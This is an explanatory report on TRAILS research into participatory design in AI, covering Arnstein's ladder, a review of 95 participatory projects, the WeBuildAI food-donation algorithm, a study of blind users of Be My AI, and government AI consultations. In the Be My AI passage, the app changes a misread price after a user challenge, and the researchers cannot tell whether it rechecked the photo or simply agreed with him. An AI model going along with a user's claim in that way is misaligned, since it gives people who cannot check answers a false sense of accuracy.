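# TRAILS research on participatory design and stakeholder involvement in AI

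## What TRAILS is and why it studies participation

The Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society (TRAILS) is a research consortium of the University of Maryland, George Washington University, Morgan State University and Cornell University. Its members study what makes artificial intelligence (AI) systems worthy of trust. They hold that the people an AI system affects should help design, evaluate and govern it. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) fund the work.

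The NSF announced TRAILS on May 4, 2023, with an award of $20 million. It was one of seven new AI institutes in a $140 million round, according to the University of Maryland's launch release, *UMD Leads New $20M NSF Institute for Trustworthy AI* (2023). The money arrives in installments, and HigherGov's *Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society (TRAILS)*, a copy of the federal award record, lists $17.19 million committed by September 2025 for a term from June 2023 to May 2028.

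Hal Daumé III, a computer scientist at Maryland, directs the institute, and David Broniatowski, an engineering professor at George Washington, is deputy director. GW Today's *Researchers at the Heart of AI Look to the Future* reported in March 2026 that more than 100 researchers now take part. They work in four strands, whose names have changed since the original award. TRAILS's *Research* page and the agenda for its March 2026 conference list the same lead for each strand as the 2023 launch release did.

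| Strand today | Name in the award record | Lead | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participatory design | Social values | Katie Shilton, information studies, Maryland | Bringing the values of a wider range of people into the making and use of AI |
| Methods and metrics | Technical design | Tom Goldstein, computer science, Maryland | Algorithms and measures that reflect those values |
| Sense-making | Socio-technical perceptions | David Broniatowski, engineering, George Washington | How people interpret AI systems, and when they trust them |
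| Participatory governance | Governance | Susan Ariel Aaronson, international affairs, George Washington | How policymakers can foster trust and encourage participation |

Researchers at Morgan State, led by Virginia Byrne, work across all four strands on community projects about AI and education. NIST staff collaborate on benchmarks, test beds and certification methods.

### Where participatory design comes from

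In participatory design, the people who will use a technology, or live with its effects, share in the decisions about its design. Magana Arango and Shilton, in *Frameworks, Methods and Shared Tasks*, trace the practice to Scandinavia in the early 1970s, when employers were bringing computers into the workplace and trade unions wanted their members to have a say. The unions often worked with academic researchers, and their main aim was to make the workplace more democratic.

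The early practitioners also had a practical complaint that system designers tended to overlook tacit knowledge, meaning what a worker knows from doing a job and may never have put into words. Because that knowledge is hard to get by asking for a list of requirements, they turned to "cooperative prototyping", in which designers and workers made something together and learned from each other.

From the start, there were two reasons for participation, one about power and one about knowledge. Both carried over into participatory AI, which involves people outside the development team in designing, building, evaluating or governing an AI system. The two don't always go together, because a company can learn a great deal from people without giving them any say.

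### The ladder of participation

The standard tool for judging how much say people have comes from a city planning paper, Sherry Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969). It draws its examples from American federal programs of the 1960s: urban renewal, anti-poverty work and Model Cities, a scheme to revive poor urban neighborhoods. The paper ranks public involvement on eight rungs by how much power citizens have over the result. The bottom two, manipulation and therapy, are "nonparticipation". The next three, informing, consultation and placation, are "tokenism", because citizens can speak but nobody has to heed them. The top three, partnership, delegated power and citizen control, are degrees of real power.

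In cases of manipulation, a local anti-poverty agency would set up a neighborhood council with no real function and ask its members to sign a proposal for a $2 million-a-year service center. Nobody told them that the center would only refer residents to the same waiting lines at the same offices across town. The members signed and proudly spread the news that they had participated. Once the center opened, the old offices refused to see anyone without a pink referral slip from it.

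Arnstein illustrates consultation, in the middle of the ladder, with a meeting in New Haven, Connecticut. Officials had already written a Model Cities grant application when they called 300 residents together and asked for a show of hands for and against each part, such as a health clinic. An observer said it was a little like asking who favors motherhood.

New Haven also provides an example of delegated power, which is near the top of Arnstein's ladder. The meeting had added to a long-standing suspicion, and residents demanded control of the program. People in the Hill neighborhood formed a corporation, and the city gave it $110,000 of a $117,000 federal planning grant to hire its own planners. The corporation also held 11 of the 21 seats on the board that would review its plan. The city council still kept a final veto, which is why Arnstein would not put any Model City on the top rung.

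Arnstein called the ladder a simplification. She wrote that real programs might need 150 rungs and that neither the "have-nots" nor the "powerholders" are a single bloc. The ladder is still useful for AI, because calling something a "workshop," an "advisory board," or, as in New Haven, an official exercise in participation reveals almost nothing about who decides.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system under uncertainty. Trustworthiness is the set of qualities that make a system deserve trust, such as safety, reliability and acceptability to the people it affects. People can therefore trust a system that is not trustworthy, or fail to trust one that is.

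Magana Arango and Shilton use three categories of trust from earlier research on automation. Dispositional trust varies with a person's culture, age and personality. Situational trust depends on circumstances such as the difficulty of the task, the perceived risk and the person's confidence or mood. Learned trust comes from past experience, including experience of how well the system performs. Many of these factors are unrelated to the system's quality, so trust can rise even if the system doesn't improve.

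A case from two outpatient clinics in Kano, Nigeria, comes close to showing people relying on an AI system more than its performance justified. TRAILS (2026) described it in the agenda for its March conference. Community health workers drafted care plans, received feedback from a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots), and changed their diagnoses, test orders and prescriptions in response. Reviewers who judged the feedback from patients' charts rated it well. But when the researchers compared the plans with on-site physicians' assessments and laboratory results, they found no significant improvement in diagnosis or treatment, which could also mean that the study was too small to detect a modest benefit.

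Michelle Mazurek of the University of Maryland and Adam Aviv of George Washington University found that a chatbot's politeness masks subtle biases and safety risks, which TRAILS calls a "charisma trap" on its *News* page.

At the launch, Daumé warned against trusting AI too much or too little. People "overtrust" AI systems when they rely on them for things the systems cannot do, and may hand over their own power in the process. They "undertrust" when they avoid a system that would have helped them. In the University of Maryland release, he said the goal was for people's trust to match what a system deserves. TRAILS sometimes writes as if it also wanted people to trust AI more, which is a different goal. In its overview, it promises research "that over time will increase trust in AI".

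### The argument for participation

Put in order, the case that TRAILS researchers make runs like this:

1. The developers of an AI system lack knowledge that the people it affects have.
2. If those people take part in the work, developers gain that knowledge.
3. Developers use it, and the system becomes more trustworthy.
4. People may then come to trust the system.

All four claims are largely empirical. Any of them could hold for one project and fail for another, so each needs its own evidence.

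The claim that developers lack knowledge is the easiest to support. Arnstein gives an example from Denver, where Model Cities planners saw that local shops overcharged poor residents and concluded that the residents needed consumer education. The residents knew that the shopkeepers also gave credit and advice, and were often the only people nearby who would cash a welfare check. After hearing this, the planners dropped the education program and agreed to set up credit institutions. Similarly, Michael Madaio, a research scientist at Google, told the 2026 conference that people who check AI-generated images of other cultures may approve a picture as accurate because it shows a landmark from the right country. They may know too little to notice mismatched cultural details or harmful connotations.

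Participation can sometimes supply what is missing. GW Today reported that community workshops held by Madaio and his colleagues in three South Asian countries led to five new metrics for evaluating such images. In *It Doesn’t Know Anything About my Work*, Watkins, Moss and colleagues studied an AI assistant in a manufacturing setting and found that evaluations drawing on its users' expertise gave a more nuanced picture of its performance. Both findings are about better evaluation, not about whether anyone then built a better system.

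Participation can also produce misleading information. In the 1960s, surveys repeatedly found that poor mothers most wanted small playgrounds for their children. Arnstein points out that most of the women did not know what else was available and assumed that a small request had the best chance. If they had known that free health insurance was possible, they might not have ranked playgrounds so high. AI developers run the same risk whenever they ask people to comment on a system without telling them the alternatives, including not building it.

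The most important claim is that participation makes a system more trustworthy, but this depends on developers acting on what they hear. Magana Arango and Shilton say that red teaming, in which participants deliberately try to make a system fail, improves the system only if developers can fix the faults that participants find. If trustworthiness includes being acceptable to the people affected, then asking those people is part of finding out whether a system is trustworthy, and to that extent the claim is true almost by definition. The same isn't true of safety and reliability, because a system that a community helped to design can still give wrong answers, which only testing will reveal.

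The institute's researchers are more careful about trust than its publicity is. "Ultimately, we can't control whether people trust AI or not", Shilton said in UMIACS's *What Is Participatory Design in AI?* (2026), a short article from Maryland's computer studies institute. She added that developers can control whether a system is trustworthy, and that "we think" participation matters for that. Her review with Magana Arango of 95 participatory AI projects suggests that people who take part may better understand a system's risks and performance and so trust it more. But they warn that building trust this way takes a lot of resources, and that the effect may reach the wider public only indirectly. One could add that participants who learn how often a system fails may well trust it less, which would be a success by Daumé's standard of matching trust to what a system deserves.

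Magana Arango and Shilton call the relationship between participation and trustworthiness "complex and unproven". TRAILS makes an older and much stronger claim on its *Our Mission* page, that there is "no trust or accountability in AI systems without participation of diverse ...". Taken literally, the part about trust is false because, in line with Daumé's account of overtrust, people often trust systems that nobody consulted them about. The sentence makes more sense as a claim about deserved trust, which needs the same evidence as the claims above.

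Another argument for participation, which doesn't depend on trust, is that AI systems increasingly make decisions that govern people's lives, and in a democracy people ought to have some say in what governs them. Magana Arango and Shilton make this point too, and it is close to what the Scandinavian unions wanted. It is a moral and political claim, so a finding that participation left a system no more accurate would not refute it. Developers would have to do more to satisfy it, though. Consultation may be enough to pass on knowledge, as it was in Denver, but people have a say only if they have some power over the result.

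### From "marginalized" communities to "all Americans"

TRAILS has changed how it describes the people who should take part. In the 2023 launch release, the University of Maryland said the institute would help shift AI toward a practice driven by ethics, human rights and input from "communities whose voices have previously been marginalized". The award record also commits the institute to a special focus on "historically marginalized and minoritized groups". In its current overview, TRAILS says it aims to support communities in order to "create equal opportunities for all Americans to shape and benefit from AI". The description of Shilton's strand now refers to "all Americans" as well.

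None of the sources cited here gives a date or reason for this change in wording, so it is hard to say when it happened. NIST (2023) still has "marginalized" on a page last updated in February 2025, but that shows only that NIST did not change its own text. George Washington University hosts both versions, with the older wording on its TRAILS research page and the newer on TRAILS's *About* page. By March 2026 GW Today was describing the mission in nearly the words of the launch release, but it mentioned input from "communities" and left out the part about marginalized voices.

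The difference matters for the argument about knowledge because the older wording referred to the people most likely to know what developers don't, since AI development had left them out. According to HigherGov's copy of the award record, AI can do particular harm to communities that have no part in developing it. "All Americans" includes those communities but gives a project no reason to look for them first. It also leaves out people abroad, such as the patients in Kano. However, the current overview still includes the promise to "listen to" and "learn from" communities, and the award record, last modified in September 2025, retains its original language about marginalized groups.

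## The review of 95 participatory AI projects

TRAILS's main study of what participation in AI looks like in practice is the 2025 review by Magana Arango, a Colombian doctoral student at Maryland, and Shilton. In April 2024 their data were still "an initial dataset built by TRAILS", according to *What Participatory AI looks like today* (2024), the University of Maryland's notice for a workshop where people could use and add to the data.

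The two researchers asked three questions about participatory AI projects. Which theoretical frameworks do they use? Which methods do they use, and how do they turn steps of AI development into tasks that developers and outside participants carry out together? How might these approaches support trust in AI, or AI that deserves trust?

### How they chose and coded the projects

Because many participatory projects never lead to an academic paper, Magana Arango and Shilton searched Google and YouTube as well as Google Scholar. They looked for material from 2017 to 2024, first in the summer of 2023 and again a year later. They searched in English and Spanish, which helped them cover Latin America, but they searched for projects in Asia and Africa only in English.

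The review included only projects in which people outside the core research team had helped to develop, design, evaluate, audit or govern an AI system, which ruled out purely theoretical papers. Most teams described their projects as participatory. A few never used the word, but the review included their projects because they involved outside people in practice.

The researchers stopped searching when they no longer found projects that added a new region, theoretical approach, form of participation or method. This is a sensible way to catalog what people have tried, but it doesn't give a good estimate of how common each approach is. If 200 projects had run much the same workshop, the review would have included the first few, and the rest would have added nothing new. Common approaches are therefore probably underrepresented in the sample, and the review's percentages describe only these 95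 projects.

The researchers then read or watched each source and coded it for region, type of organization, methods and "lens", meaning the assumptions and motives behind a project. They found 17 lenses. Some projects stated theirs, and for others the researchers inferred one from how the project described itself. A project could have several lenses and several methods. Only 57 of the 95 described their methods in enough detail for the researchers to work out which steps of AI development participants took part in.

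### Who ran the projects, and how

North American and European projects make up 52% of the sample, or about 49. Asia has 8, Africa 7, Latin America 6 and Oceania 4, and partners in more than one region ran another 14. Those figures add up to about 88, and the authors' manuscript doesn't account for the other seven. The low count for Latin America may reflect how easy projects are to find online more than how many exist in the region. In TRAILS's *Developing a Better Understanding of Global Participation in AI*, Magana Arango points to a long tradition of collective decision-making there.

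Three lenses (participatory governance, civic engagement and human-centered design) cover 38% of the projects. African projects tended toward decolonization and "data justice", which looks at who holds power over data. Participatory feminism appeared only in Latin America. Human-centered design, inclusive design and "techno-solutionism", the belief that technical innovation can fix the problem, were more common in richer countries. With six or seven projects in a region, though, one or two more could change these patterns.

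Workshops and working groups were the most common method, at 14%, followed by interviews at 12%, crowdsourcing at 7% and surveys at 4%. Magana Arango and Shilton present these figures as shares of projects, but they also report that 68% of the 19 inclusive-design projects and 60% of the 22 human-centered ones used at least one of the common qualitative methods. The low figures make more sense as shares of all the methods recorded, since one project could use several.

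The review compares sectors by example and gives no totals. Governments used participation mainly to make AI policy. Canada held working groups, public comment periods, workshops with companies and seminars with activists, while Colombia used only public comment and small groups of experts. Between the first and second searches, information about projects in several countries disappeared after changes of government, and Colombia's AI policy website went offline. Companies leaned toward techno-solutionism. In Google's SynthBio project, for example, a language model wrote first drafts of data entries and crowdworkers edited them.

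Nonprofits preferred data justice, decolonization and civic engagement, and the researchers credit them with some of the most innovative projects. That judgment depends partly on which organizations count as nonprofits. One of the researchers' leading examples is WeBuildAI, a food-donation algorithm made with a Pittsburgh charity, but the WeBuildAI paper's eleven authors all worked at universities.

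### Shared tasks across the AI lifecycle

The AI lifecycle is the sequence of work on a system, from choosing the problem to deciding whether to use the result. Magana Arango and Shilton adapted theirs from a machine learning textbook by Daumé, the TRAILS director. It has seven stages, and they found shared tasks at each:

1. Choosing the problem. In a project on Indigenous AI, Indigenous participants contributed stories and counter-narratives to help define what the technology should do.
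2. Choosing indicators and data. In a project on legal discovery, the search for documents relevant to a lawsuit, role-play and simulation helped people from different disciplines share what they knew.
3. Collecting and labeling data. The Open for Good project encourages people to donate data.
4. Selecting, training and improving the model. First responders labeled social media posts about Hurricane Dorian, then checked in real time how accurately a model sorted them.
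5. Designing the interface. Nurses helped to design the interface of a system that detects sepsis.
6. Auditing. At the Defcon security conference in 2023, the US government invited security experts and other participants to provoke errors in large language models.
7. Deciding on adoption and use. Wikipedia communities work with engineers to adapt automated moderation to their own needs, and then audit whether it reflects their values.

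Large language models involve another step, the design of prompts and other ways of interacting with the model. The researchers found no organized effort to study how communities choose prompts or how those choices shape the results, though prompting could be called participatory already because users do it. Their last search was in the summer of 2024, so this describes the field at that time.

### A worked example: WeBuildAI

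*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) was an attempt to involve people without technical skills in training a model, the stage where they seem to have the least to offer. The researchers worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, which collects surplus food from shops and other donors and has volunteers drive it to organizations such as shelters and food pantries. Its dispatchers decided by hand which organization got each donation, sometimes handling more than 100 donations in a day. They often chose for convenience, and 20% of the recipient organizations ended up with 70% of the donations.

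Any algorithm for this job has to balance need against distance. Sending food to the nearest organization saves volunteers' time, but donors are often in wealthier areas, so the food tends to stay there. The researchers wanted the people involved to settle that trade-off. They recruited 23 participants from the charity's staff, its donors, its volunteers and the recipient organizations. They left out the people who eat the food, explaining that these people generally knew nothing about how the service worked and that the charity had no contact details for them. Staff at the recipient organizations spoke for them.

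Each participant first answered 40 to 50 questions. In each one, they chose which of two made-up organizations should get the donation. The descriptions of the organizations covered factors people had raised in earlier interviews, including travel time, local poverty and income, access to fresh food, the number of people served and the weeks since the last delivery.

From these answers the researchers built a model of each person. It gives an organization a score, which is a weighted sum of its factors:

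score = (weight 1 × factor 1) + (weight 2 × factor 2) + …

Suppose a volunteer's weights are 2 for poverty and −1 for travel time, with both factors scaled from 0 to 1. A pantry with poverty of 0.8 and travel time of 0.5 scores 1.1. A shelter with poverty of 0.4 and travel time of 0.1 scores 0.7, so the model ranks the pantry higher. Real people are less consistent, so the method treats each answer as a comparison of two scores with random noise added, and training estimates the weights that best explain all of a person's answers.

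Participants could also write their own rule by giving points to each factor. Fifteen of them later compared their two models without knowing which was which. Ten chose the trained model and five the rule they had written. One man kept his own rule, although it predicted 76% of his answers and the trained model predicted 90%, because he thought policy should come from principles and not case-by-case reactions.

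*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), which describes the voting method behind the project, reported that the trained models were roughly 90% accurate. In the final results, the models matched people's answers to 50 new questions between 56% and 94% of the time, with an average of about 83%. Outsiders can't easily check the work because the answers are not public. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) reuses 45 answers from each of 19 participants, with the original researchers' permission.

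When a donation comes in, each person's model ranks all possible recipients, and the system combines the rankings with a voting method called the Borda rule. If there are *m* recipients, the one a model ranks first gets *m* − 1 points, the second gets *m* − 2, and so on down to zero for the last.

On average, the participants gave 46% of the voting power to the charity's staff, 24% to recipient organizations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. The invented rankings below, with one model for each group, illustrate how much unequal voting power can matter.

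| Model | Votes | First choice (2 points) | Second choice (1 point) | Third choice (0 points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46 | Shelter | Pantry | Youth center |
| Recipient organizations | 24 | Youth center | Pantry | Shelter |
| Volunteers | 19 | Youth center | Shelter | Pantry |
| Donors | 11 | Pantry | Youth center | Shelter |

With one vote each, the youth center wins with 5 points, ahead of the pantry with 4 and the shelter with 3. With the weighted votes, the shelter, which is the staff's favorite, moves from last place to first with (46 × 2) + (19 × 1) = 111 points, ahead of the youth center with 97 and the pantry with 92. In the real system, the staff have the most votes and also make the final choice, through a dispatcher who sees the top twelve organizations. Participants mostly approved of both arrangements because they thought the staff knew the operation best and that a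 person might know things the algorithm didn't account for.

Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm on five months of past donations. It spread food more evenly than the dispatchers had, with a Gini index of 42 compared with their 68, on a scale where 0 means that every organization gets the same number of donations and 100 means that one gets them all. The algorithm also sent more food to poorer areas, and the median trip fell from 6.15 miles to 5.5.

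These are good results, but it is hard to know how much of the improvement is due to participation. The study compared an algorithm with busy people working partly from memory. An algorithm designed by the staff alone might have done as well, but the researchers did not test one. Picking recipients at random gave an even more equal distribution, with a Gini index of 32, though it did nothing to favor poorer areas.

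There is better evidence that participation brought out new knowledge. Staff had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but the volunteers' models varied a lot, and some weighted recipients' needs as heavily as travel time. After seeing the models, one staff member said, "Maybe [volunteers] don't care as much." Staff also discovered that they disagreed among themselves about whether to favor large or mid-sized organizations.

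However, the method can capture only certain kinds of knowledge. Participants could say which of two organizations should get the food, but the questions did not let them object to the choice itself. *What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?*, which uses assigning students to schools as its case, argues more broadly that building algorithms from individual preferences may hinder social justice.

### From shared tasks to trust

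Magana Arango and Shilton link each shared task to trust through what participants learn, and to trustworthiness through what developers can then do better.

| Stage | What participants come to understand | What developers can do |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Why someone chose this problem for automation | Pick a problem that suits the setting |
| Choosing indicators and data | Why the developers selected them | Choose with more knowledge of the setting |
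| Collecting and labeling data | What the data include and leave out | Spot bias and unacceptable uses |
| Training and improving the model | What the model optimizes | Choose and tune a model that suits the setting |
| Designing prompts | How prompts affect outputs | Standardize ways of interacting |
| Designing the interface | What outputs do and do not represent | Show what people need to interpret outputs |
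| Auditing | How often outputs go wrong, and how | Find out which outputs are unacceptable |
| Adoption | Risks, performance and effects on an organization's norms | None listed |

This knowledge bears on situational and learned trust, but not on dispositional trust, which depends on the person.

The table lists effects that the researchers reasoned could occur. They did not measure anyone's trust before or after a project, so the table doesn't show whether the effects occur or how large they are. It is more useful as a list of hypotheses to test. A proper test would compare participants with similar people who had not taken part, and would check whether the participants' trust had moved closer to the level the system warranted.

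WeBuildAI provides some evidence from interviews, though it had no comparison group. Participants told Lee and colleagues that the charity's openness to different groups made them trust both it and the algorithm more. One volunteer, however, trusted the charity less after seeing that its staff gave little weight to poverty, income and food access, which mattered most to her. She still trusted the algorithm because everyone had helped to make it.

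A donor's comments suggest why such trust may not spread to the public. He thought the algorithm was fair because he had come to know and trust the researchers during the project. The charity had 380 eligible recipient organizations, and hardly any of their staff or clients had met the researchers. They would have to trust the process without evidence or judge the algorithm by where the food went.

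### The atlas of 131 projects

In *Voices in the Loop*, Mushkani (2026) added further cases to the 95 projects to make a public database and map of 131. He included only projects with a documented way for affected people or frontline workers to influence decisions, so user testing alone was not enough. Of the 131 projects, 38 are in North America, 27 in Europe, 16 in Africa, 11 in Asia, 7 in Latin America and 5 in Oceania, while 11 span regions and 16 are global.

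The most interesting figures are about where in the lifecycle people took part. A project can count at more than one stage.

| Stage | Projects, out of 131 |
|---|---|
| Problem formulation | 85 |
| Governance | 72 |
| Evaluation | 57 |
| Data collection | 37 |
| Deployment | 33 |
| Design | 24 |
| Model training | 16 |
| Model development | 9 |

People outside the development team often help to decide what a system is for and to evaluate it afterward, but they seldom help to build the model. WeBuildAI is unusual because they did. This matters because many decisions about how to weigh one value against another, such as need against distance, take effect in the model. People who help only at the start have to rely on developers to carry out their wishes.

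Mushkani warns that the database is not a census of the field. He searched mainly in English and German, and he gave 25 records the lowest of three grades for evidence. Participation in model training may also be harder to document than a public meeting about goals. His data include the review's, so the two can't independently confirm each other.

Magana Arango and Shilton had called for fuller reports of who took part, how much power they had and what they changed. Mushkani turns a similar demand into four items that any record of a participatory project should give:

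1. The stage of the lifecycle at which people took part.
2. Who they were, as groups or organizations.
3. Which decisions they influenced.
4. How their input became a decision.

He treats a record without them as insufficiently documented, regardless of the project's claims. A record that meets the standard lets others examine the participation, but doesn't show that the participation was good. WeBuildAI would meet it easily. Staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organizations helped train the model and influenced how it balances need against distance, and weighted votes turned their input into a decision. Readers of the entry could also see that the second item doesn't include the people who eat the food.

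## TRAILS projects with affected groups

TRAILS's projects differ widely in how well they would meet Mushkani's standard for recording participation. One study, with blind users of an app that describes images, is documented in detail. For several other projects, TRAILS and its universities have published only plans or short news stories.

### Blind users and an app that describes images

Be My AI is a feature of Be My Eyes, a smartphone app for blind people. The user takes a photo, and an AI model describes it and answers follow-up questions. In *Say It My Way*, Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied how much control blind people have over those answers. Daumé and Hernisa Kacorri, an information studies professor at Maryland, were among the researchers. The TRAILS grant and a federal disability research institute helped fund the work.

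Eleven blind adults took part, and each received $300 for an estimated 15 hours. They began in a lab, where they tried tasks such as finding an exit door while the researchers taught them ways to steer an AI model. For the next ten days, they used the app in their daily lives and sent in their conversations with it. In a final interview, they explained what they had wanted from the app and how well it had worked. The researchers collected 55 conversations from the lab and 363 from daily life.

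The main complaint was that the app's answers were too long. In daily life, users typically entered about 10 words per conversation and got 160 back. They also couldn't ask a question along with the first photo, so they had to wait through a general description before they could say what they were looking for. Six of the eleven thought this was a serious limitation. One woman who was trying to find her keys said, "it gave me a bunch of information that I did not want".

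Other problems would be easy for a sighted developer to miss. The app gave locations relative to the photo, such as "top left of the image", which is little help to someone who can't see the photo. Participants wanted locations relative to their hand, their body or a familiar object. When a photo was unusable, the app gave general advice, such as holding the camera steady, though usually the object was out of focus or partly out of the frame.

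Participants found some ways around these problems. One told the app that she was blind and needed to know what was around an object, and got a fuller description of nearby things. Another said her next photo would show her hand touching a bottle and asked whether to move left, right, up or down. Nine people broke a task into smaller questions, which the researchers had not taught them to do. Mostly, though, people just asked a question, and some said the techniques from the lab didn't come naturally.

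About 79% of the conversations from daily life were short and, by the participants' own count, successful. Participants couldn't always check the answers, so this figure doesn't measure accuracy. A few accepted wrong readings of microwave panels and washing machine knobs. In the lab, one woman rated a description "helpful" although she couldn't find the door from the app's answers alone.

When the app gave the price of a dog bed as $699.90, one man asked whether the label actually said $69.99. The app gave correct information after challenges like this, but the researchers couldn't tell whether it had checked the photo again or simply agreed with the user.

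Many participants were careful about when to rely on the app. Some wanted a sighted person to read medication labels, and one said she would not use the app on the street because it would distract her from her surroundings. This is close to what Daumé means by matching trust to what a system deserves. But 93% of the conversations took place during leisure activities and 85% when the user was not in a hurry, so the study is weaker evidence of how people behave when a mistake would have serious consequences.

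Participants had control over the data and withheld ten conversations from the public dataset, which contains the other 408. They had much less control over the app, which did not remember their preferences from one conversation to the next. They suggested a "hurry mode" for short answers and better help with aiming the camera, but Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues don't report that the company changed anything in response. Participants joined the lifecycle at the evaluation stage, after the product was finished, and any effect on its design depends on the developer, which was not part of the study.

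### A student project that checks AI answers

In the summer of 2025, five undergraduates spent ten weeks on the problem of unreliable answers. Zamiri Zeraati oversaw the team, and Kacorri was one of its mentors. The University of Maryland's *TRAILS Summer Fellows Develop Technology to Enhance Reliability in AI Responses* (2025) describes their prototype app, VerifAI, which works like this:

1. The user uploads a photo and asks a question.
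2. The app puts the same question to an AI model many times.
3. It measures how similar the answers are.
4. If they are similar enough, the user gets an answer. If not, the app suggests taking another photo or asking a person.

Some blind users already do this by hand. A participant in the Be My AI study said she would ask about a color a couple of times to see whether the answer stayed the same. The method works best when a model is guessing, because its guesses are likely to vary. It can't catch an error that the model makes every time, such as reading $69.99 as $699.90 in ten tries out of ten.

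According to the university, "direct participation" by blind and low-vision (BLV) people shaped the design from the outset. Its article gives only one specific example, a student who took part in interviews with "a BLV participant." The article doesn't say how many others were involved or what they changed, and it reports no trial of the app with users. The participation may have been better than the article suggests, but it isn't documented well enough to meet Mushkani's standard.

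### Robotic pets and other work under way

Kacorri is also working with Chung Hyuk Park and Zoe Szajnfarber of George Washington University on robotic pets for autistic children. The robots would work alongside caregivers and therapists in the home, where families often struggle to get specialist support. The project received one of the first TRAILS seed grants, according to the University of Maryland's *TRAILS AI Institute Announces First Round of Seed Funding* (2024).

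The team planned to involve autistic children, their parents or caregivers, and support specialists in the design. Robinson (2024), in *Integrating Robots in Homes to Support Autistic Youth*, reported that their feedback would help refine what the robots do. Before getting that feedback, the team had already chosen to work on robots with several senses that adapt to each child. "We saw a critical need to create a robotic solution", Park said. Families could shape the robot, but it's less clear that they could have asked for something else, such as more hours with a therapist. There seem to be no published results yet, so it isn't known what difference the families made.

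TRAILS also names parents, emergency managers and visual artists as contributors to its research. The project descriptions give them very different roles:

- **Parents:** Sheena Erete of Maryland and her colleagues planned a participatory design study with young people, parents and educators. They wanted to learn how communities define AI literacy and what they need for long-term AI education, according to TRAILS (2025). This would bring people in early, while the researchers are still working out what to build.
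- **Emergencies:** Erica Gralla and Rebecca Hwa of George Washington University planned to use data from the 2025 Los Angeles wildfires to examine how people decided to evacuate. In this description, the people affected provide evidence but don't help to make design decisions, and emergency managers don't appear.
- **Artists:** Soheil Feizi of Maryland and Robert Brauneis of George Washington University received funding to study whether image generators copy artists' styles and how copyright law might respond. The summary of their project doesn't mention artists taking part.

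These are short summaries of grants, and the teams may have involved more people than the summaries suggest.

The review of 95 projects proposed that participation affects trust but did not measure this effect. Another grant could help fill that gap. Under it, Magana Arango and three Maryland colleagues planned public red-teaming competitions for generative AI to study how taking part changes participants' trust. Ideally, they would also check whether that trust becomes better matched to how trustworthy the systems are.

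### Whether governments use public comments

Susan Ariel Aaronson, who leads the governance strand, has studied what happens when governments ask the public about AI policy. In *Missing Persons*, Aaronson and Zable (2023) examined national AI strategies in a sample of 68 countries and the European Union to see whether governments had consulted their citizens and responded to the comments. They concluded that policymakers were missing an opportunity. They released a working-paper version only three months after the NSF announced TRAILS, so the study is probably background to the institute's research rather than a result of it.

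Aaronson's more recent work is more clearly connected to TRAILS, whose grant supported it. Aaronson and Moreno (2025) compared three public consultations in *Lost in Translation*. The US government asked about "open" AI models, whose inner workings anyone can download. Colombia asked about a roadmap for ethical AI, and Australia about how to support responsible AI.

| | United States | Colombia | Australia |
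|---|---|---|---|
| Open for comment | February 20 to March 27, 2024 | January 29 to February 6, 2024 | June 1 to August 4, 2023 |
| Submissions | 326 | 73 | 510 (447 public) |
| Largest group | Individuals, 74% | Academics, 58% | Individuals, 36% of public submissions |
| Background material | Definitions, and 9 questions with 52 sub-questions | A draft roadmap that was hard to find | A discussion paper and related documents |
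| Official response | Said it had "listened to concerns", without details | Said comments had "improved" the roadmap, without showing changes | Published a report linking comments to planned measures |

These numbers are tiny for whole countries, roughly one submission for every 50,000 Australians and one for every million Americans. The WeBuildAI researchers learned a lot from just 23 people, but they recruited participants from each group they wanted to hear from. These governments mostly heard from whoever happened to learn of the consultation and had time to reply. In Colombia, only three of the 73 responses came from civil society organizations.

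Aaronson and Moreno used a scale from an association of public participation practitioners to judge how much the public could influence policy. Its levels, from least to most public influence, are informing, consulting, involving, collaborating and empowering, much like the upper part of Arnstein's ladder. Aaronson and Moreno added two levels after consulting: acknowledging comments and being responsive to them. They found that all three governments had acknowledged comments but none had been responsive.

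The case against Colombia is strong because the government published its final roadmap six days after the consultation closed, with the same structure and content as the draft and no changes marked. When the researchers asked, the science ministry replied that its staff had carefully analyzed the comments and used the relevant ones. That may be true, but nobody outside the ministry can check it without a list of changes.

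Aaronson and Moreno's verdict on Australia seems too harsh given their own evidence. The Australian government set out what people had told it and what it planned to do. In response to calls for specialist oversight, it created a temporary expert group to advise on AI safeguards. It also responded to particular submissions, including one from an anonymous member of the public. Aaronson and Moreno wanted to see comments change policy, which is a reasonable test, but their scale puts Australia level with Colombia despite a real difference between the two countries.

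Australia also made the most effort to reach people, with a virtual town hall for 345 participants and several roundtables. The consultation overlapped with an official report on Robodebt, an automated program that had unlawfully demanded money back from welfare recipients. Aaronson and Moreno suggest that the scandal made people more willing to comment.

Most of their eight recommendations aim to reach and prepare more people, for example through publicity, online town halls and AI education. Those would help with the low turnout, but more comments will have little effect if officials ignore the ones they already get, so the recommendation to show how comments affected decisions matters more. In an earlier paper on the American consultation alone, Aaronson found the dialogue between officials and the public dysfunctional and recommended alternatives such as citizen science, in which members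 of the public help to do research, according to George Washington University's *The US Government's Response to Public Comment on AI* (2025).

In August 2026, TRAILS announced a grant for Joseph Dunne of George Washington University and Katie Shilton and Jwan Khisro of the University of Maryland to carry out case studies of local government in Maryland and Washington, D.C. They will study how officials define trustworthy AI and whether officials involve the public in decisions about using it. The work has no results yet. The public's influence could be easier to trace in these cases than in a national consultation, because a city or county has to decide whether to use a particular system and on what terms.

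### Public participation in evaluating AI

Laura Fichtner, a postdoctoral researcher at TRAILS, argued in 2026 that technical metrics are not enough to evaluate AI. According to TRAILS, she called for participatory approaches that include diverse viewpoints, alongside efforts to develop national standards.

The Be My AI study supports her argument. A test of whether the app had correctly located an object in a photo could count "top left of the image" as fully correct, and blind users had to explain why that answer was not much use. But the study also shows why participation can't replace technical testing, since some of the same users accepted wrong answers that a sighted tester could have caught.

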